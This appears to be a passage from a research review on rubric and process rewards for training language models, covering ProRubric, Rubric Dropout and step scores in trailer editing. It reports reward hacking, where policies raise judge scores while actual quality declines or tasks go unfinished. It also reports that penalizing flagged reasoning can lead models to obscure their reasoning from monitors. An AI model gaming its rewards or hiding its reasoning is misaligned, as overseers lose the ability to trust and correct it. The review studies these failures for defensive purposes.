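The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. If it meets each criterion i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, it earns the points with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ. Raising one criterion's probability therefore raises the group's at a rate equal to the product of the other probabilities. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, that rate is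 0.81 for the hard criterion and 0.09 for each easy one. Under a plain sum with equal weights, improving any of the three raises the expected score at the same rate.

ProRubric also adds a negative criterion to each group. This "failure clause" names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness, both in per cent. Coverage is the HealthBench score under criteria written for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

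| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Plain sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

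Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so addition explains part of the damage. Shortening the answers recovered almost none of it. Every trained policy in the table still remained far below the untrained model. The paper attributes the remaining gap to addition between groups, but the single-group version contradicts this because it did no better with nothing left to add up. Faults that the rubrics omit are a plausible cause of the rest.

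Putting all the criteria in a single group also makes success rare again, because an answer must meet every criterion to score at all. In about two thirds of the sampled groups of rollouts, every rollout received the same reward.

The failure clauses raised appropriateness from 34.5 to 36.8, which is the closest measurement of what negative criteria add. The gain is small compared with the variation between runs. The clauses had a clearer effect when the researchers edited finished answers before any training. An edit that recommended an unnecessary high-risk test changed the reward by +0.3 points under the plain sum, −1.4 with grouping alone and −5.8 under ProRubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had named targeted negative criteria as a next step but had not tested them. Such criteria can only penalize faults that someone has thought of in advance.

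In medicine, a model trained to copy example answers to the same kind of question did better than models trained with any of these rewards. It scored 66.3 per cent on appropriateness, with coverage about equal to ProRubric's, but lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, where ProRubric lost 0.1. The effect of the plain sum varied by subject, with appropriateness falling by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rising by 16.0 in writing.

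### Dropping criteria at random

A trainer can also change which criteria count at each step, so that no single trick always raises the score. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at every training step. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

If the trainer drops each criterion with probability f, the average difference between two answers' total points is multiplied by 1 − f, but GRPO largely undoes this when it divides by the standard deviation. The remaining effect is noise, which is greatest for an answer whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion and smaller for one that is slightly better on many. Yang and colleagues present this as the intuition behind the method and do not claim to have shown that it is the cause.

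The experiments trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers to other questions. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 per cent. The table gives the stronger judge's average score from step 400 to step 600.

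| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Dropout hardly changed the peak in most runs. The peak without dropout was 67.5 per cent, ten points above the best late average with dropout, so stopping at the peak helps more than dropout if the trainer can tell when to stop. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, dropping about 60 per cent of the criteria gave 27.7 per cent, slightly worse than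 dropping none.

Nearly every result comes from a single run. In the only repeated setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria dropped, the second run scored 23.1 per cent instead of 26.2, which erases the 3-point gain in the table. The larger gains in science are more convincing.

Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates, because a remaining copy can still reward a trick after the other is dropped. If three criteria check for the same thing and each is dropped with probability 0.5, all three are dropped only 12.5 per cent of the time. A version that drops similar criteria together scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher in the six comparisons. The largest gain is measured against the lower-scoring of the two repeated runs.

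These experiments mainly test protection against a judge's mistakes. The stronger judge also scored answers with a rubric, so it could not detect faults that the rubric left out.

### Step scores in video editing

Step scores carry a similar risk, because a policy can collect approval for sensible-looking steps without finishing the task. In October 2026, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, observed this while training a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. The model chose shots, put them in order, cut them to length, and added sound and transitions, as four separate types of task. A judge model scored each turn, and the advantage of turn t in rollout i was

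A_{i,t} = A_i(outcome) + λ A_{i,t}(process)

The process term compares the turn's score with those of the same turn in other rollouts and divides the difference by their standard deviation, so even small differences between scores can have a large effect. One run kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another kept it there until update 20, reduced it to zero by update 30 and then used only the outcome. The table has no separate column for the ordering task but includes it in the overall score.

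| Training | Choosing shots | Cutting | Sound and transitions | Overall | Rollouts stopped by a budget limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Faded process weight | 0.804 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The policy made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 under outcome-only training. Each extra look at the footage may have been reasonable, but together they often used up the budget before the policy delivered a result. Its score for choosing shots was about the same as the 0.478 a policy would get by selecting every shot.

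Gradually reducing the weight to zero removed most of this damage. On the three shorter task types, the average score was 0.568, about level with 0.559 for outcome-only training. The benefit came mainly from sound and transitions, where rollouts are much longer and mix good and bad turns more evenly. This fits the argument for step scores.

The evidence for that benefit is limited. Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, so the schedule may not suit other tasks. Only 26 test tasks covered sound and transitions, and their outcome scores came entirely from a Gemini model. The process judge was a different Gemini model, so the two may share some biases.

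### Penalties that teach concealment

Penalties on steps can also change how much of its reasoning a model reveals. When a monitor finds cheating in a model's written reasoning, penalizing the model can fail to stop the cheating and lead it to obscure its reasoning instead (Baker and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025, cited by Wong and colleagues). Wong and colleagues also cite later work suggesting that the same may happen when the monitor reads only the model's outputs.

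A judge that reads only the reasoning could then give higher scores while the cheating continues. The same problem affects any step score or negative criterion that depends on the policy's account of its own work, since a drop in flagged errors may mean that the policy is making fewer errors or only that it is disclosing fewer. Checking the actions themselves, such as the commands an agent ran or the files it changed, can help distinguish these cases.
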